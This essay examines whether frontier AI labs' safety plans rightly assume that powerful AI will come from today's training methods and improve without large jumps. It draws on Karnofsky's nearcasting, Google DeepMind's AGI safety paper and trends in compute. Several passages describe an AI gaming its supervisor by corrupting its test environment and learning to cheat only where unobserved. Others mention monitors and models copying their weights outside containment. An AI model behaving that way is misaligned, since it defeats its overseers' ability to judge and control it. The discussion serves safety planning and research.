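# The assumption that today's AI methods will continue, in the safety plans of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

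## Nearcasting and the premise that powerful AI comes from today's methods

Nearcasting is a way of planning for very powerful AI by supposing that it arrives soon, or at least in a world much like the present one, and asking what its developers should do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, proposed it in August 2022. Its most common version also assumes that people will build the AI with the kind of methods AI companies already use. In 2024 and 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, or senior researchers at them, published accounts of how they mean to make very powerful AI safe, and these accounts start from much the same assumption.

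Karnofsky's subject was *transformative AI*, which he had defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

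### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In *pretraining*, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text and other data and have it predict what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction.

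A pretrained network continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or carry out tasks, so developers train it further on feedback. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, people rate the network's answers, or an automatic check scores them, for example by testing whether a program runs or a sum is right. The developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Karnofsky calls this "trial and error", though he adds that the trials are not blind, because each one provides information about how to adjust the system.

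More recently, developers have also learned to use more computation when a model answers. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers, and developers train it with feedback to use those steps well. With the same weights, a longer chain or several attempts at a problem will often produce a better result. Shah and colleagues use "current paradigm" to mean the whole approach of scaling up computation and data and turning them into abilities through learning and search.

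The developers therefore know how they trained a model and can test what it does, but they only partly understand how it works internally.

### Alignment and misalignment

That gap makes alignment difficult. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, defines alignment narrowly as developers being able to confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. Definitions of misalignment vary more. For Shah and colleagues, it occurs when an AI system knowingely causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that the system "knows" are wrong. (They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.) If an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they call that a mistake,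 and they leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment more broadly than Google DeepMind does. Its definition includes any behaviour that is not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, including actions taken for a user that have unintended bad consequences. The burnt-out transmission line would probably count under this definition.

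Training an AI on feedback is risky because it rewards whatever looks good to the supervisor. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, gives the example of an AI that writes a program that seems to work but also quietly corrupts the development environment, so that the program appears to perform better than it did. The supervisor misses this and rewards it. If the supervisor catches and penalises such tricks, the AI may learn to stop, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will notice, and the two look alike during training. This argument is specific to one method of training, so someone who expected powerful AI to come from a quite different method would have to start the analysis again. That is why the premise about methods matters so much to the plans.

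### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky turned to nearcasting out of frustration at how hard it was to say what anyone should do about advanced AI, which he thought might make this the most important century in human history. Steps that help under one theory of how events will unfold do harm under another. If alignment is very hard, for instance, it makes sense to press every developer to slow down. If it is fairly easy, it may be better to help the most careful developer build advanced AI first, which speeds up the race. Such questions are difficult to settle for a technology that may be decades away and may take any form.

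Karnofsky defines nearcasting as trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI, assuming that the key events happen very soon, or in a world otherwise very similar to today's. The name plays on "nowcasting". The polling site FiveThirtyEight used to publish a Now-Cast, which projected who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier to estimate than the result on the actual date. Karnofsky chose "near" because he thought that imagining transformative AI today was "a bit much".

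Karnofsky offered several reasons for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. Because a nearcast is concrete, planners can work out what they would do in that case, then ask how the real future is likely to differ and whether the difference changes the advice. He also argued that if transformative AI comes soon, it will more probably come from familiar methods, and there will be little time to think when it does. Thinking done in advance is therefore most useful if the assumption holds. Finally, people who repeat the exercise periodically can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from it. He said the field had few other feedback loops, though he did not claim this was a good one.

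The argument from stakes is the most interesting of these because it supports planning on the premise without requiring the premise to be likely or giving evidence for it. A planner who gave today's methods only a modest chance of leading to transformative AI could still accept the argument if advance planning would do much less good in the other cases.

Karnofsky's main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, while most of humanity's impressive knowledge rests on observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. Still, he thought the evidence against such reasoning was weaker than its critics suppose, because earlier futurists rarely did things that forecasters now recommend, such as putting numbers on their predictions. He thought the skill lies in knowing which features of a scenario can be relied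 on. For example, one can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

One reader objected to the name "nearcasting" because election forecasters have a track record and quick results to learn from, and nearcasters have neither. The objection seems fair, since a nearcaster whose recommendation changes from one year to the next learns that the situation, or their opinion of it, has changed, but not which recommendation was right. The premise about methods eases the problem a little, because if powerful AI will resemble today's models, then experiments on today's models are evidence about it. The 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* reports Karnofsky's more recent view that the field, once devoted largely to theorising, has become far more practical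 and now has plenty of concrete projects with clear goals.

### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky worked through one nearcast in detail. It is about an imaginary AI company, Magma, which he borrowed from a 2022 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how today's training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, using what Cotra calls *human feedback on diverse tasks*. Roughly, the company gives an AI a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of work until the AI becomes good at earning approval on all of it. Magma can also delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe in the meantime, either because Magma is well ahead or because its nearest rivals are about as cautious as it is.

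Otherwise not much has changed. Deep learning has advanced, and researchers may have improved on the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), but models still gain their abilities by trial and error, and people still understand little of what happens inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not yet fully automated science or pushed economic growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present world rate.

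Karnofsky thinks Magma faces two risks. If it deploys its system, it may release an AI that has learned the wrong goals and can act on them. If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy one instead. Because the scenario fixes the training method, he can be specific about what Magma should try. It should make its feedback more accurate, for example by splitting a hard task into pieces that people can judge, or by having one AI argue against another. It should train the system on unusual situations, look for security holes that a misaligned AI could exploit, and keep testing whether these measures work. It might also learn to read the model's internal state. He judges the risk from misaligned AI to be serious but not inevitable.

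Karnofsky pointed out that the scenario implies a very rapid transition, because the world still looks much like today's when transformative AI is only a year away. He thought this was a key way in which reality would probably differ, though he still expected change to come much faster than most people imagine. He kept the abrupt version because one momentous decision over one very powerful system is easier to think about than a long run of small ones, each over a model slightly more capable than the last. He also thought that the sooner transformative AI comes, the faster the transition is likely to be. He listed big, fast jumps in capability among the uncertainties that matter most, and described them as central to the thinking of the people most confident of failure. In later posts he sketched successful outcomes for both a gradual and a more sudden transition.

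### What the companies published

The companies accept Karnofsky's premise about methods and mostly plan for a long series of small decisions. Google DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps while the inputs to AI development grow gradually. OpenAI writes that it used to think of AGI as a single discontinuous moment but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Bowman, more cautiously, expects the period of roughly human-level AI to arrive gradually but thinks it could end abruptly if AI systems speed up AI research enough.

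The documents do not all carry the same authority.

| Document | Date | Author | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Checklist* | 3 September 2024 | Sam Bowman, Anthropic | Personal view, which he shared with the company's permission |
| *How we think about safety and alignment* | March 2025 | OpenAI, unsigned | Company position |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | 30 authors at Google DeepMind | Company approach, in the form of a research agenda |
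| *Putting up Bumpers*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog | 2025 | Sam Bowman, Anthropic | A researcher's proposal |

Bowman says that nothing in *The Checklist* is a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of its major points. OpenAI's post represents the company's position, and it drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported in early March that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its history. Each company also has a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that ties tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

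Karnofsky, Bowman, and Shah and colleagues also differ in how strongly they commit to the premise. Karnofsky stipulates it to see what follows. Bowman treats his assumptions as uncertain but plausible enough to plan around, and one of them is very close to the definition of nearcasting: transformative AI, if it is possible, will probably arrive this decade, in a business, policy and cultural setting "not wildly different from today". Shah and colleagues argue that their premise is probably true. They also give a practical reason for it, in line with Karnofsky's approach, which is that nobody can design safeguards without some basic picture of how developers will build the AI.

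### Whether nearcasting influenced the companies

Citations offer little evidence that it did. Shah and colleagues list no work by Karnofsky in their long bibliography, and they name a 2023 statement by Anthropic as the discussion most similar to their own. They do list the Cotra essay from which Karnofsky took Magma. Neither OpenAI nor the text of Bowman's *The Checklist* mentions Karnofsky or nearcasting. Bowman's omission is weaker evidence, since he says that most of his ideas come from outside Anthropic and that he cannot credit everyone who influenced him.

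The contents of Google DeepMind's plan are more suggestive of borrowing from Karnofsky, though common sources would explain the similarities at least as well. Nearly everything he recommends to Magma has a counterpart in the plan, including better feedback with the help of AI, training on unfamiliar cases, computer security against the model itself, stress tests, and research into what happens inside the network. Karnofsky had also proposed elsewhere writing an "anytime alignment" strategy, a set of practices for the case where transformative AI suddenly turned out to be months away, and Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" for much the same reason. But computer scientists have long used the word for algorithms that can give a usable answer whenever someone stops them. The recommendations weren't Karnofsky's alone either. He says he drew heavily on conversations with Cotra, Paul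 Christiano and Carl Shulman, and Google DeepMind's plan cites Christiano's work directly, going back to papers from 2017 and 2018.

Bowman's use of "transformative AI" is a clearer sign of nearcasting's influence, because that was Open Philanthropy's term. But he defines it himself, as AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, and the term is six years older than nearcasting.

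The one firm personal link between nearcasting and the companies' safety plans is Karnofsky's job at Anthropic. He joined in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the companies' central safety documents (Fortune, 2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says in its profile of him that he works on designing the policy and on other preparation for highly advanced AI. But Anthropic had adopted the policy in 2023, and he arrived four months after Bowman published *The Checklist*. The companies share Karnofsky's premise, but nothing on record shows that they took it from him. They may have reached it independently, since a company that expects to build powerful AI within a few years will naturally start planning with the methods it already uses.

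## Google DeepMind's argument that today's methods will continue

Shah and colleagues defend the premise at much greater length than OpenAI or Bowman do. Their *current paradigm continuation assumption* is that, for the foreseeable future, the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable. They define the paradigm, present two objections, either of which would defeat the assumption if true, and make six claims in reply. In July 2025 Samuel Albanie, one of the authors, discussed the paper on AXRP, an AI risk research podcast. He and the host spent nearly 15 minutes on this assumption, longer than on any other topic.

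### What the paradigm includes

The definition has three elements: scaling, the use of learning and search, and better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation and data. Learning means adjusting weights, and search means using computation while answering to explore possibilities and pick a good one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016, used both. Its developers trained neural networks on records of games, and the program then used the networks to look ahead through likely continuations before each move. Shah and colleagues treat AlphaGo and large language models as the central examples.

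They also include what developers build around a model, such as the software tools it can call and the "scaffolding" code that turns a language model into an agent able to act over many steps. A definition limited to the model's weights would exclude performance gains from these additions, which can be large. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the field, gives the example of the model GLM-5.1. Its score on 100 software engineering tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when its tools, context and feedback were changed but its weights were kept frozen.

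The paper gives two examples of what its definition would exclude. One is a system that makes minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. The other is mind uploading, in which engineers would copy a human brain into a computer and run it there. Few people in the field expect either to produce the first AGI, so the definition still covers a wide range of approaches.

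The definition also shapes the safety plan. Developers who rely on learning and search need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones and stays accurate when the system becomes more capable than the people judging it. This is why the plan emphasises *amplified oversight*, the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Such judgements will take a lot of resources, and developers can supply them only for situations that come up in training. Shah and colleagues therefore also want training that seeks out cases where the model fails, and monitors that use few resources and pass only the most suspicious outputs up for full review.

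### Whether progress will stall

The assumption would fail if progress under the current paradigm slowed drastically before AI became capable of severe harm. Shah and colleagues address this possibility for the period up to 2030, about as far ahead as they think anyone can estimate the inputs to AI development, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. They argue that computation, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven past progress, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for five years, and that this growth will keep producing more capable systems.

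The historical claim has the most evidence behind it. The authors begin with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which make use of computation have beaten specialised ones in the end, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They then turn to *scaling laws*. Several teams found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and weights. For computation the curve has roughly the form

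L = a × C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the computation, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computation lowers the error by about 11%, however much computation the developer has already used. One of these studies, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, found such trends across six orders of magnitude. Lower error at predicting text is not the same thing as skill at useful tasks, but the authors also cite a 2024 study by David Owen which found that average performance across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from computation too.

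Under a law of this form, each extra unit of computation improves performance less than the one before, so steady progress needs inputs that grow exponentially, as they have so far. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithms also improved, and between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Researchers combine the two as *effective compute*, which counts a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of computation. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, so effective compute was growing roughly elevenfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 185,000.

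Could it go on? A fourfold yearly increase is faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Shah and colleagues rely here on a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Sevilla's team asked whether a developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030, about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. They examined four possible bottlenecks:

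- **Power.** The run would need data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which the study expects to be available in the United States. Spreading the training over several sites could bring in more.
- **Chips.** The study projects enough capacity for a single run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the H100 being Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. This estimate is very uncertain.
- **Data.** Growth in online text, together with large stores of images, video and audio, should be enough.
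- **Latency.** Each training step takes some minimum time, which limits how much training fits into a few months. The study found that this limit would not bind by 2030.

Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether anyone would pay for it depends on how valuable the models trained along the way are. The potential return is large, since wages and other labour income make up over half of world output.

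Google DeepMind devotes one paragraph to the claim that more inputs will continue to produce more capable AI. It says it would be surprising if a relationship with such a long record broke down now, but admits that it might. It describes the evidence about the past as strong, the evidence that inputs can keep growing as "solid", and the support for continued returns as "reasonable". That ranking seems right to me, but the conclusion depends most on the claim about continued returns, which is an extrapolation.

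Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, one of this year's leading models. That is about 50 times the figure for GPT-4, some three and a half years earlier, or roughly threefold growth a year. Fourfold growth a year would have produced an increase of about 130 times. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the autumn of 2030, developers would have to increase the computation another 200 times, or almost fourfold in each of the four years.

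Two models are too few to establish the trend, and GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest run of 2026. Outsiders have to estimate how much computation the companies used because the companies seldom publish the figures. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the companies know these figures and could release them immediately.

Data on chips also suggest that fourfold growth is getting harder. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. A training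 run that grew fourfold a year would then need a share of the world's computing power that grew by more than half every year. Developers could manage this only for a while, by training for longer, using chips more efficiently or taking capacity away from customers.

Efficiency is harder to check, because the recent figures are mostly about prices. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the cost of getting a given score from a model has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which means it halves in a little over three months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Better algorithms explain some of this, as do better chips, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and competition. The price of using a model is therefore weak evidence about whether the computation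 needed to train one still halves every eight months.

Capabilities, meanwhile, have kept rising. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. So the evidence since the paper appeared favours its conclusion, that progress would not stall, more clearly than it favours the paper's assumed growth rate for training computation.

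### Whether another paradigm will take over

The assumption would also fail if developers abandoned the current paradigm for a better one. Shah and colleagues reply that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and skills. The cost of training frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and companies put the money into data centres and chips that suit today's methods and that a new paradigm could not use as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a workforce in today's methods. Coursera, an online education company, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023.

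The head start has grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These sums cover running models for customers as well as training. Revenue has helped to pay for them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

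Google DeepMind infers that, as long as the current paradigm keeps producing progress, few people will have a reason to invest in alternatives, which are riskier, take longer to pay off and could leave expensive data centres without a use. It acknowledges that if the computation required for frontier AI keeps growing exponentially, the capital required will too, increasing the reward for finding a cheaper method. On balance, it still expects the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

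The counterargument has become stronger as spending on computing has risen. A company that spends $40 billion a year on computing would gain enormously from a method that needed a tenth as much, and a newcomer with no data centres has no existing investment to lose. A small share of research money may also be enough to start a shift to a new method. Deep learning became the main approach in computer vision within a few years of 2012, although most specialists had built their careers on other techniques. The head start of today's methods makes a slow, expensive alternative unlikely to succeed, but it matters less against one that quickly proves much better.

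Finally, Shah and colleagues say they know of no alternative, established or emerging, that comes close to competing with today's methods. They concede that this is not decisive, because many paradigm shifts have happened in the past and they cannot know everything that AI developers are working on. They write that if a shift did happen, they would need to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

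Sutton is now working on a possible new paradigm. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The founders aim to build a system with a trillion adjustable parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. They have not built it yet, so it does little to weaken the claim that no mature rival exists. Even if Oak Lab succeeds, its agents might not count as a new paradigm, because they would still rely on learning, as Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm requires.

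### Reasoning models and the breadth of the definition

The same question has already come up with reasoning models. OpenAI called them a "new paradigm" when it introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. Until then, developers had improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more data. o1 added a second method, which was to train models to make good use of more computation on each answer. Someone who had forecast AI progress from pretraining alone would have missed an important source of it.

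Shah and colleagues put chatbots and reasoning models "on the same spectrum" and regard reasoning models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities, not as a fundamental change. They cite older evidence that using more computation for search brings smooth gains. In 2021, for instance, Andy Jones showed that developers of game-playing programs descended from AlphaGo could trade computation in training for computation during play at a predictable rate while keeping the same playing strength. Other researchers found that sampling many answers from a language model makes it much more likely that at least one is correct. A single chain of thought is a looser kind of search than AlphaGo's, because the model need not compare alternatives systematically, but it also uses extra computation to find a better answer.

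Both descriptions are reasonable. OpenAI was describing a new way to make models more capable, while Google DeepMind was asking whether its safety plan would still apply, and it mostly did. Developers still set the weights of reasoning models by gradient descent, and the models still need feedback on their behaviour. Shah and colleagues even suggest using them as slow, expensive monitors of other systems. Reasoning has also changed where computation matters. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

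Defining the current paradigm broadly enough to include reasoning models makes the assumption more likely to be true, since fewer developments could falsify it, but also less informative. By the same standard, the Transformer's replacement of earlier networks counts as an algorithmic improvement within the paradigm, and most of what researchers now consider missing might count as well. In an interview with CMSWire, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said known techniques still had plenty of headroom but that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates included continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning. Under this definition, someone can therefore believe both that the current paradigm will continue and that nobody yet knows how to build AGI.

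This matters because some systems inside the definition would not suit the safety plan. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to foundation models (large general-purpose models) whose abilities come from gradient descent. They set aside the risk of *goal drift*, in which a model reasons so powerfully while in use that its concepts change and its goals change with them, possibly undoing its safety training. They think this may require a significant change of architecture, because the designers of today's networks gave up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning to make training faster. A network without that limitation could still depend entirely on learning and search, so it would count as a continuation of the paradigm while undermining part of the plan.

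Oak Lab's agents would pose a similar problem. An agent that learned from its own experience after release would keep changing after its developers had tested it, and much of what it learned from would not be feedback they had chosen. Amplified oversight improves the feedback developers give, so it would influence less of what the agent learned.

The plan therefore depends on a narrower assumption than the one the paper defends: that powerful AI will come from large models that developers train mostly before release, with feedback they control. Much of the evidence for the broad assumption also supports the narrow one, because the money, skills and past progress are all in large models of this kind. But the narrow assumption is less certain, and the paper's two examples of a paradigm shift, rule-based systems and uploaded minds, don't test it.

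### Planning without certainty

Shah and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that safeguards require some picture of how developers will build AI. This argument does not depend on the answers to these questions. Before engineers can decide what to protect or monitor, they need to know whether there will be a set of weights that a thief could copy, a training stage in which to correct behaviour, or outputs that a monitor can check. And if highly capable AI could arrive by 2030 through the current paradigm, developers need safeguards for that case, whatever they think of the other cases. In their *anytime approach*, Shah and colleagues therefore favour measures that fit the way developers build models now.

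The argument is sound, but it shows only that planners need a working assumption and should prepare for the most plausible case first. It does not make that case more probable, and Karnofsky's argument from stakes has the same limitation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes nearly this position in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025). He calls the defence of the assumption "strong and convincing" and accepts the assumption for the purposes of the plan, though he thinks Google DeepMind should be more uncertain than it seems to be. He is less willing to accept setting aside some of the problems that the plan leaves out. For example, he suspects Google DeepMind is already wrong to think goal drift is a distant problem.

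A developer who put the chance of a shift in methods at 30% rather than 10% would still prepare first for today's methods, but would have reason to spend more on research that might help if those methods were replaced. Shah and colleagues say such research is worth funding, and mention the mathematical theory of agents, the science of deep learning and formal methods, which use proofs to establish how a system will behave. They concentrate instead on techniques that fit into current development, which they consider appropriate for a frontier company's main effort. Mowshowitz replies that it would be a major mistake if everyone made that choice. He would like universities to take on the longer-term work but doubts that they have the speed, resources or willingness to take risks, and he thinks Google would be a great place to do it.

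## The assumption that capabilities grow without large jumps

The plan by Shah and colleagues also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The plan needs this second assumption because powerful AI could arrive suddenly even if developers build it with today's methods. If a company trained a somewhat larger version of today's chatbots and found that it could do every job in the economy, the company would understand the training method but would have tried its safeguards only on far weaker systems. Shah and colleagues think that after such a leap they would very probably have missed some major problem.

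The assumption rules out gains in capability far larger than would be expected from the added computation and research. It does not limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. If developers put ten years' worth of computation and research into one year, ten years' worth of progress in that year would be consistent with the assumption.

### Which surprises the plan can absorb

Continuity lets a developer prepare for the models it could build over the next few steps in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking, and strengthen the isolated environments where it runs them before they can copy their own weights to an outside computer. If one of its beliefs about safety is wrong, the error should show up in a model only slightly stronger than the last. The developer still has to look ahead, but it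 can do so by extrapolating trends. Without continuity, it would need safeguards against almost any capability appearing at any time, which Shah and colleagues judge to be impractical.

Under these safety plans, a sudden improvement is acceptable as long as a model does not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Reliability matters because the harms of concern involve long, complex plans. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Surprises must also be rare enough that the developer has the resources for an emergency response to each, and confined to a narrow skill, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will usually lack something else that a real attack requires.

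The condition about narrowness is more convincing for misalignment than for misuse, because a misaligned model acting alone needs every skill its plan involves, while a criminal using a model can supply the skills it lacks. None of the conditions is quantified, though the paper later treats a rise from chance to above 90% on a task as the kind of jump that would be most worrying.

### How steady progress can look sudden

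Shah and colleagues measure continuity against inputs because they also think AI may come to speed up AI research. To show how, they use a model of growth by the economist Charles Jones, which Ege Erdil and colleagues applied to software in 2024:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort to improve it, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding effort helps when many researchers work at once, and β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

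Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computation c. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I = cA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = θc^λ × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is 1, the software improves exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If γ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This happens when r = λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1.

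The table illustrates the difference by showing how long each stage takes, in arbitrary units, for two values of β. In this example, θc^λ = 1, λ = 1 and A starts at 1.

| Stage | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Second doubling | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Third doubling | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| First ten doublings together | 3.75 | 15 |
| Next ten doublings together | 0.94 | 60 |

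With r = 1.25, efficiency grows about a thousandfold in 3.75 units of time and another thousandfold in less than one more unit. The formula reaches infinity at t = 5, so some limit it leaves out must take effect before then. With r = 0.83, the second thousandfold gain takes four times as long as the first.

Ideas keep getting harder to find even in the fast case, where each doubling of efficiency requires 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much research as the one before. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, so they finish in 1.74/2, or 87%, of the time. Efficiency would rise smoothly, without a jump, if plotted against total research effort, but the curve would become almost vertical if plotted against the date. With β = 1.2, each doubling requires 2.3 times as much research, so it takes longer than the last even with twice as many researchers.

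It is uncertain which case is closer to reality. Erdil's team estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, but the standard error was 0.15, which puts 1 only slightly more than one standard error away. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1, but the differences from 1 were not statistically significant. The model's simplifications also bias it in both directions: leaving out experiments, which need computation as well as thought, makes it overestimate speed, while holding the stock of chips fixed makes it underestimate speed.

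Economists disagree just as widely. William Nordhaus put growth of 20% a year at least a century away, while Tom Davidson's model gives a median of three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of human cognitive work to nearly all of it. In a survey of AI researchers that Shah and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

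### The argument from feedback loops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an abrupt transition, argues that intelligence differs from other technologies because it can improve itself. He lists five features of the search for better AI designs that could make progress explosive: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. In a cycle, for example, an AI's output pays for more hardware, which makes the AI more productive. In recursion, the AI improves the process that improves it.

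Shah and colleagues accept that all five will matter and that cycles and recursion could cause drastic acceleration. They reply that the acceleration would come through the inputs, because AI systems would be doing far more research, and that capabilities would still follow those inputs smoothly. The growth model supports this logically, but continuity is then much less reassuring in practice than it seemed, because a safety team that used to have a year between one step in scale and the next might have a few weeks.

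The plan responds that AI must speed up safety research too. It expects this to happen in the near term, since AI can help with tasks that safety and capabilities research share, such as running experiments and creating datasets. Over the longer term, it says, it is hard to predict which will benefit more. Safety research starts from a small base. Globaia, which charts trends in AI, reports figures from Anthropic showing that 6% of the company's research and development computation went to safety in one week of July 2026. The true share is somewhat higher, because Anthropic counted work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities. Even if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, legislatures, company boards and outside inspectors will not work any faster.

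Continuity also makes the other half of nearcasting less plausible, the idea that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post, points out that if progress is continuous, politics and everyday life will become strange before they become extremely strange. The world will still look familiar just before transformative AI only if the transition is sudden, as in Karnofsky's Magma scenario. Continuity makes experiments on today's models more informative about later ones, but it gives less reason to expect that today's laws, rivalries and public attitudes will still be in place.

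### Jumps in the history of technology

Shah and colleagues first give historical evidence for continuity. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. Since they had searched extensively, Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. She also found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

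One good explanation for why jumps are rare is that when thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If every problem has to be solved before the technology improves, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternative ways to improve the technology, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which is steadier than any one of them. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first.

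This reasoning covers steady work on an established approach. The paper acknowledges that a new paradigm could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, so its assumption of continuity depends partly on the assumption that today's methods will last. It also accepts that a new technique within the current paradigm could cause a jump, though it considers this unlikely. Transformers follow a different scaling law from the recurrent networks they replaced, and another change of that size could start well above the existing curve.

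### Forecasting benchmark scores

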